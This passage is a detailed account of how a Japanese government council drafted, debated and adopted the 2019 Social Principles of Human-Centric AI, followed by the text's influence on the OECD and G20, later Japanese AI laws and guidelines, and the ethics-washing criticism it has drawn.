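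JILIS had objected that a phrase about strengthening Japan's scientific knowledge "by AI" made no sense if AI meant complex information systems in general. The secretariat rewrote the phrase to say that AI would speed up science. Urakawa wanted the old wording back because it referred to knowledge that Japan had built up but not yet digitised, and the adopted text uses the old wording.

### The definition of AI and the duty to explain

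The bankers' association, JEITA, JILIS, Fujitsu and one individual all found the draft's definition of AI, "highly complex information systems in general", too broad. The individual asked how complex a system had to be to count as AI, and pointed out that the draft listed AI alongside connected devices and robotics, although its definition would cover both.

Nakagawa thought the council could defend either a definition suited to current AI or one wide enough for later kinds. Urakawa recommended a short definition from a companion paper to the EU's draft ethics guidelines. This definition described systems that behave intelligently by analysing their environment and acting. Kitano replied that the boundary of intelligent behaviour was vague. He also expected that nearly every advanced system would soon contain some AI, which would make the broad definition accurate.

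The chair and vice-chair kept the broad scope but changed the reasoning for it. The December draft used "AI" to mean complex information systems and explained why in a footnote. The adopted text moves the explanation into the body and cites definitions from the EU and a 2016 Stanford report, both of which it describes as ambiguous. Its new argument is that complex systems will commonly contain AI, or technology with the same features and problems, so the Principles should apply to all of them. This argument is better because it doesn't depend on classifying systems such as payroll software as AI. In the official English version, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, part of the improvement is lost because the council is still described as regarding AI as complex information systems.

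On the duty to explain, Fujitsu had written that different uses need different levels of reliability. In response, the secretariat added a requirement to build mechanisms that ensured appropriate and reliable results for each use. Nakagawa thought this sounded very strict for developers, since an error in a shop's loyalty points matters less than one that affects someone's property or body. Hori pointed out that the addition also disrupted the logic of the sentence, in which a proper explanation was supposed to produce trust. He suggested adding only the word "use", so that explanations would suit both the use and the situation.

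The adopted sentence follows Hori's suggestion and keeps the ending *nakereba naranai* ("must"), which BSA had wanted to remove. In the English translation, however, appropriate explanations "should be given". Two sentences later, the same Japanese ending is translated as "must" in a call for a mechanism to ensure trust in AI. A company that reads only the English would therefore find the duty to explain weaker than the duty to ensure trust, a difference that does not exist in the Japanese.

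JILIS raised a related concern about fairness in the draft, which said people should be free from unjust discrimination "under AI's design concept". The phrase was close to Kidawara's idea of judging a system by its designers' purpose. JILIS feared that it would lead readers to hold developers responsible for every use of their products. The secretariat kept the phrase, saying it had chosen it to spare developers an excessive burden.

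### Data, and the government's own policies

The anonymous organisation illustrated its request by noting that a system that recommends novels need not be as accurate as one that predicts whether a borrower will default. Nakagawa, who had helped write the privacy principle, readily accepted the changes to it. He said the draft had never claimed that all AI was risky, and that AI could also help people avoid harmful AI. The adopted text calls for data to be handled with care appropriate to its importance and sensitivity, and for technical and non-technical safeguards where AI may raise the risk of harm.

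The wording on cross-border data was more difficult to settle. The December draft already called for data from all fields to be available for mutual use across borders. In response to BSA, the secretariat added that data should "flow" across them. Nakagawa warned that the government might contradict its own law, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries without comparable protection. Kitano added that the wording had to match Japan's position at the G20. The adopted text refers to "effective use" across borders, on condition that privacy and security are ensured, which gave BSA little beyond what the December draft already contained.

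On the request to protect trade secrets, Kitano said that companies' secrets deserved protection with or without AI. But the United States and China were then in dispute over Chinese demands for technical information, and Nakagawa thought that mentioning trade secrets might look like taking a side. Urakawa said that a company could find it hard to tell which of its data were secret. The council had never discussed the subject, and the final text leaves it out.

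The secretariat had also written that the government would further open up the data it held, in a form that AI could analyse. Kitano objected that this meant all of its data, and that the council could not commit the government to that. He had read the sentence correctly, but BSA had asked only for non-confidential data, and the secretariat had left out that limit. Nakagawa moved the discussion further from BSA's request by treating it as a matter of data portability. Nobody proposed restoring "non-confidential". Kitano suggested a milder sentence on digital government, but the adopted text does not include one, and its last principle ends as it did in December, with a call for regulatory reform.

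### The comparison with the EU draft

The secretariat compared the council's text with the draft ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group had published in December 2018, and found the contents broadly similar. Japan's draft was more specific about education, while the EU draft was more specific about putting principles into practice. The EU draft included a checklist for assessing systems, examples of redress such as compensation or an apology, and a recommendation that developers build privacy, security and legal rules into a system from the start, which it called "X-by-design".

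The secretariat found that two of Japan's seven principles, fair competition and innovation, had no counterpart in the EU draft. Sugiyama suggested that Japan could promote these abroad as its own. They do set the Japanese text apart, but partly because the council wrote mainly for legislatures and government, which make competition law and fund research.

The council borrowed little from Europe's practical guidance. The secretariat suggested adding "security by design", partly to answer the individual who worried about identical systems. Nakagawa found the term too narrow and thought "safety by design" would come closer. The adopted text contains neither phrase and has no checklist.

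### Human intervention by design

JEITA's proposal led to the meeting's most important disagreement with Europe. To prevent excessive automation, JEITA wanted the text to allow for people to intervene where appropriate, depending on the technology's maturity and its effect on society. The secretariat turned this into a sentence saying it was desirable to design systems so that people could step in and make the judgement. Nitta connected it with the EU draft, which he said included ideas such as a stop button for malfunctioning systems.

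Every member who spoke opposed adding the sentence there. Urakawa thought the human-centric principle already covered the point. Hori cited research on avoiding aircraft collisions, in which AI usually did better than people. Hatori expected similar cases in medicine and felt that the sentence would undo the council's progress. Kitano argued more generally that once AI systems of proven quality outperform people at a task, requiring a person to stay involved means accepting worse results, including deaths where lives depend on the task.

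The argument works for some tasks. When a collision is a few seconds away, a slower and less accurate human can only do harm. Ohya had made a similar point in June about systems that react faster than anyone can follow. Human supervision may also add nothing when there is plenty of time. Osaka City's AI principles provide for human supervision and for intervention procedures set in advance. A resident commenting on them warned that the check would become a formality if staff had to inspect every output by eye, and suggested that a second AI flag the risky cases for them.

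But Kitano's conclusion does not follow from the system's better average. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A supervisor who corrects 50 of the errors and wrongly reverses 30 good decisions leaves 80 errors, so the supervision helps, even if the supervisor working alone would have made far more mistakes than the system. If the supervisor instead wrongly reverses 200 good decisions, there are 250 errors, and Kitano is right. The outcome depends on how well people recognise the system's mistakes, and no one at the meeting offered evidence on that. A stop button also differs from a person who approves each decision, because it changes nothing until someone presses it.

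The council's own security principle gives a reason to keep such a button. It states that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. Good average performance is least reassuring in those situations. The members restored that warning at the same meeting, against BSA's wishes.

The objection also addressed a stronger rule than JEITA had requested. JEITA's proposed rule depended on the maturity of the technology, so it could have exempted a proven collision-avoidance system, but the secretariat had dropped this condition. Kitano came close to restoring it when he suggested a separate item on designs that allow intervention in some circumstances. He gave up the idea as the others spoke.

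Nakagawa had a different reason. He thought Europeans still believed that people could fully control AI as a tool, while the Japanese approach was to work with AI as part of the environment. This view fits poorly with the Principles, in which human dignity depends on people using AI as a tool. It is also a weak reason to reject intervention, because working with AI, as Nakagawa described it, needs a system that lets people take part. In his slides of 5 March 2019, people who work jointly with a system are inside the loop, while those who only give commands to a system that runs by itself are outside it.

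The adopted principle keeps its December wording. It requires people to judge and decide for themselves how to use AI, but it does not require a way to interrupt a system once it is running.

### The last changes

Kitano told the members that this was their last meeting for the time being. They left the remaining decisions to him and Sudo, who were to consult the writers by e-mail until about 7 March and then send the text to the AI Strategy Expert Meeting in mid-March.

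The adopted text contains some additions that the members had not discussed on 28 February. The mechanism for ensuring trust now covers algorithms as well as data. A new footnote lists concerns on which the EU's experts had not reached agreement: identifying people without consent, hidden AI systems, scoring citizens without consent, lethal autonomous weapons, and possible longer-term dangers. According to the footnote, Japan should consider these as necessary. Ataka had asked in May 2018 for a ban in principle on AI weapons. The Principles mention them only in this footnote, which the English version omits.

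The EU guidelines were also still changing. The final version appeared on 8 April 2019, ten days after the Principles, according to a comparison table from the communications ministry.

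## Adoption in March 2019, and what became of the text and the council

After the AI Strategy Expert Meeting, the ministers of the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council made the final decision on the text.

### The ministers' decision of 29 March 2019

The ministers met at the prime minister's office from 8:10 to 8:37 in the morning and also dealt with smart cities, start-ups and a new research programme, according to minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office. Takuya Hirai, the science and technology minister, said he wanted to adopt the Principles that day and use them at the G20 and elsewhere to lead the international debate. Yuichiro Anzai, the chair of the AI Strategy Expert Meeting, told the ministers that Sudo's group had worked on the text for about a year. When Hirai asked whether they could adopt the text as drafted, nobody objected.

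Near the end, Toshimitsu Motegi, the minister for economic revitalisation, questioned the title. He preferred a phrase about people being the main actors in an AI society, but said it did not matter if the decision was already final. Hirai replied that they had been thinking of the English term "human-centric". Hori and Ataka had objected to the title at the council's first meeting, but that had not changed it either.

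The decision made the Principles the common position of the ministries but not law, and Parliament had no part in it. The Principles create no offence or fine, so a company that ignores them faces no legal penalty unless it also breaks an existing law. They commit the government only politically. Their conclusion calls on Japan to reflect them in its policies, but no ministry faces a penalty for failing to do so.

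### What the adopted text contains

The Cabinet Office's official English version begins with three values. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool without depending on it too much, and that nobody uses it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers social inequality as well as climate change.

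The next part describes the AI-Ready Society and the changes it needs in five areas: people, social systems, industry, innovation and governance. People should learn to recognise bias in data, whether it comes from statistics, social conditions or malice. Health care, finance, transport and other systems should be able to work together and share data. Work should become more flexible, and investors should put more money into start-ups. Universities, companies and the public should all take part in developing and evaluating AI. Governance should rely on technical measures by industry as well as on law, and the government should listen to people who struggle to make their opinions heard.

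The seven principles follow.

| Principle | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must not infringe fundamental rights, and those who develop, supply and use it share responsibility for the consequences |
| Education and literacy | Everyone has equal access to education in AI, mathematics and data science, from early childhood to old age |
| Privacy | AI that uses personal data must not infringe freedom, dignity or equality, even when the government uses it |
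| Security | Society studies and manages the risks, and does not depend on one or a few types of AI |
| Fair competition | Dominant countries and companies must not collect data unfairly, and wealth and influence must not become unfairly concentrated |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | AI must not discriminate unjustly, and people receive suitable explanations and chances for dialogue |
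| Innovation | Researchers cooperate across borders and share data and computing power, and the government reforms regulations that stand in the way |

These principles are mainly for national and local legislatures and governments, and for international bodies, but some passages apply to other people. For example, managers of AI businesses must understand the technology and its possible misuse, and developers should study ethics and the social sciences.

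According to a short passage after the seven principles, developers and operators should write their own principles, based on the values and social principles, and comply with them. The adopted text leaves out the six examples from the draft of 13 December. It calls for countries to reach a consensus quickly on principles for developers and operators, within a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

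The last sentence of the text provides for flexible revision as technology and society change, but it does not set a date or specify who should make the revisions. The council's rules of February 2019, which Japan's Cabinet Office published, gave the council no duty to maintain the text.

### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a set modelled on them in June. Japan's ministers had adopted their own text only about two months before the OECD, whose talks had begun in November 2017. If the council influenced the OECD, it probably did so before the ministers adopted the text, through its drafts and its members. Two council members sat on the OECD's expert group and could carry ideas between the two groups.

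One participant made the most direct claim of influence at the council's own meeting in December 2020. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the participant said that the OECD had drawn heavily on the Principles and related Japanese work, which then fed into the G20 text. In this account, other countries accepted Japan's soft law as a middle way between Europe, which favoured precaution, and the United States, which favoured development without prior permission.

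*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a journal article, reports similar views from interviews with three experts who had served on the committees behind Japan's AI principles. All three believed that the Principles and the communications ministry's two sets of guidelines had influenced the OECD.

These witnesses were well placed to know, but they were judging their own work, and neither identifies a sentence that the OECD took from Japan. They also credit several Japanese texts together. The ministry's guidelines for developers are the more likely source, because they had been public since July 2017. Tagui Ichikawa, who stood in for Sekiguchi at the council's meeting of 28 February 2019, dates Japan's active role in the OECD work to 2016, two years before the council existed (Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*).

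International work also influenced the Principles. A former council member said in an interview that the council had produced them by comparing and combining existing international texts. Ichikawa describes the publication of the Principles as partly a response to the issues around the OECD principles.

The OECD's policy database lists seven OECD principles that the Japanese text addresses, including transparency, accountability and security. The overlap could come from one text influencing the other, or from common sources and parallel work. The list has no heading for fair competition, one of the two principles the secretariat had hoped to promote abroad as Japan's own.

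Japan's role at the G20 is easier to establish because it hosted the meetings and had planned to use them, but the text the G20 endorsed came from the OECD. Both the United States and China agreed to that text, which met the condition Takeda had set for the council's own text in May 2018. Japan therefore helped spread a set of AI principles internationally, but the evidence that its council shaped their content is weak.

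### From AI Strategy 2019 to the AI Basic Plan

The Principles had a clearer effect in Japan. The strategy that Anzai's group proposed to ministers on 29 March already had nearly the same three values, and within three weeks the government presented the two documents together in the Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019). The final AI Strategy 2019, published in June, adopted the Principles. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* describes the strategy as a bargain in which the government would remove obstacles to AI and companies would comply with the Principles. Japan's action plan on business and human rights also cites the Principles as an existing measure on new technologies (Global NAPs' *Japan*).

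Putting the Principles into practice took longer. An updated strategy in June 2021 included a promise to consider regulation, standards, guidelines and audits for this purpose, according to the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021). Ichikawa found that only 2.5% of the sentences in the next version, from April 2022, dealt with AI governance, against 24% in the British strategy and 65% in a European Commission white paper. The British figure is the fairer comparison, because the white paper was largely about how to regulate AI.

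The text had called on companies to write their own principles, and some did. The Conference toward AI Network Society held hearings with businesses and researchers, and reported that many developers and service providers had used the Principles and the ministry's guidelines as references for their own rules. But it had chosen businesses with advanced or ambitious AI projects, including NEC, NTT Data, Sony and Hitachi, all of which had people on the council. The hearings therefore provide little evidence about firms that had never taken part in writing AI principles.

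In April 2024, the communications and economy ministries jointly published more detailed guidelines for businesses. These merged the communications ministry's guidelines of 2017 and 2019 with the economy ministry's of 2022, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). The Principles remained a separate document and the foundation for the guidelines. Economy ministry official Yusuke Iino explained in slides for the ministry that the guidelines kept the three values unchanged and built ten common guidelines on the Principles, adding ideas from abroad and responses to newer risks (飯野 (2024), in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*).

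The guidelines include several things the council had left out, such as a checklist, worksheets and a division of responsibilities among developers, providers and business users. Under the guidelines, companies should also consider having a person judge at suitable points, instead of leaving decisions to AI alone, to keep results fair. JEITA had requested something close to this in 2019, and every council member who spoke on the matter opposed it.

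Parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI. It also lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give businesses guidance or advice. It contains no penalties, as Ichikawa noted when the bill was before parliament, so Japan kept its soft-law approach even after putting its AI policy into statute.

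Under Article 13 of the law, a headquarters led by the prime minister adopted a guideline on the proper development and use of AI on 19 December 2025. The Cabinet Office lists ten elements in it, which match the council's seven principles almost exactly if the single principle of fairness, accountability and transparency is split into three and safety is added. The guideline is also voluntary, but unlike the Principles it has a basis in statute.

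The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan that month and a second on 14 July 2026, and it intends to revise the plan every year for now. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office still promises "human-centred" AI, but it does not mention the Principles and describes the guideline as following international norms. There is no sign that ministers have revised or repealed the 2019 text, and its main ideas remain in government policy.

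### The council after 2019

The council next met on 24 December 2020, 22 months after its last drafting meeting. It still had 25 members, including three who had replaced Hori, Maruyama and Takahara of Toyota. The members heard about ministries' guidelines, international talks and recent research. One participant thought the Principles might need minor changes as people's contact with AI changed. Another suggested that the government's overview of its AI work should show how much the Principles had contributed to each part.

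In March 2021 the members discussed whether the law should treat AI agents somewhat like companies, for example when an automated trading system causes a crash. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, one participant was troubled that foreign experts saw the council's debate as isolated from the rest of the world. The council had become a place for exchanging views, and neither meeting produced a new text.

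It held a third meeting by May 2021. Cabinet Office summaries dated 17 September and 27 December 2021 record two more that year, and a summary dated 21 December 2022 records another.

On 11 May 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a more urgent subject, the government held the first meeting of a new advisory body, the AI Strategy Council. Matsuo chaired it, Ema and Kitano were among its members, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended (Japan's Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023)). This council told the two ministries to merge their guidelines for businesses.

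The latest record of the older council is a Cabinet Office list of its 24 members as of 1 April 2023, which the secretariat filed for the first meeting of that fiscal year. The government's July 2026 chart of AI bodies includes the Promotion Council that adopted the Principles but omits the older council. A panel of 16 people from business, universities and elsewhere now provides expert advice. The government does not seem to have announced the older council's end, but that council no longer has a visible role.

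### The charge of ethics-washing

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan: Ethics-washing Society 5.0?* criticizes Japan's national approach to AI ethics from 2014 to 2023 as ethics-washing, which means adopting ethical principles to look responsible and put off regulation. The Principles are one example of that approach. It argues that the government treated ethical risks as problems of an imagined future, wrote principles without ways to enforce them, and neglected existing harms such as sex discrimination.

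The article criticises the council for having so few women. It quotes Ema, a council member, as saying that women made up 13.8% of those who created the Principles. Four of the 25 people on the official list (16%) appear to be women, so Ema may have counted others who worked on the text. With either figure, it is fair to contrast the low share of women with the Principles' value of diversity and inclusion.

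Other parts of the article's account are less convincing. It describes the Principles as essentially a consolidation of the communications ministry's two sets of guidelines, but the council wrote mainly for the state, added fair competition, and left developers to write their own rules. The ministries merged the guidelines themselves only in 2024. The article also interprets a passage about transcending borders, race and gender as a description of a utopia, but in the Principles the passage is about who should work together on research and innovation.

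The interview with the former council member further supports the charge. The member recalled a proposal for a principle against the military use of AI, in keeping with the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. Others hesitated to put something so political in an official document, and the council dropped the idea so that other countries could accept the text. The Principles were easier to promote abroad without a commitment that some governments would have found inconvenient.

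Officials and members have defended soft law on practical grounds, as Ohya did at the council's first meeting. A member of the communications ministry's group said that computer scientists and lawyers could not agree on whether people would be able to control AI, so the group wrote in abstract terms that both sides could accept.

Ichikawa makes the fullest case for soft law. He argues that laws are slow to change and can hold back innovation, while most Japanese companies follow government guidelines because officials and industry have close relations. He adds that Japan does regulate particular fields when the danger is clear, and cites the 2020 reforms that allowed driverless vehicles on public roads. But he accepts that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious users will ignore them, so by his account soft law works mainly against accidental harm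 by large companies.

It may not work even there. Company rules show that people read the Principles, but not that a bank or an employer treated anyone more fairly as a result. In February 2024, nearly five years after the ministers' decision, the OECD's policy database still listed the Principles as not evaluated.
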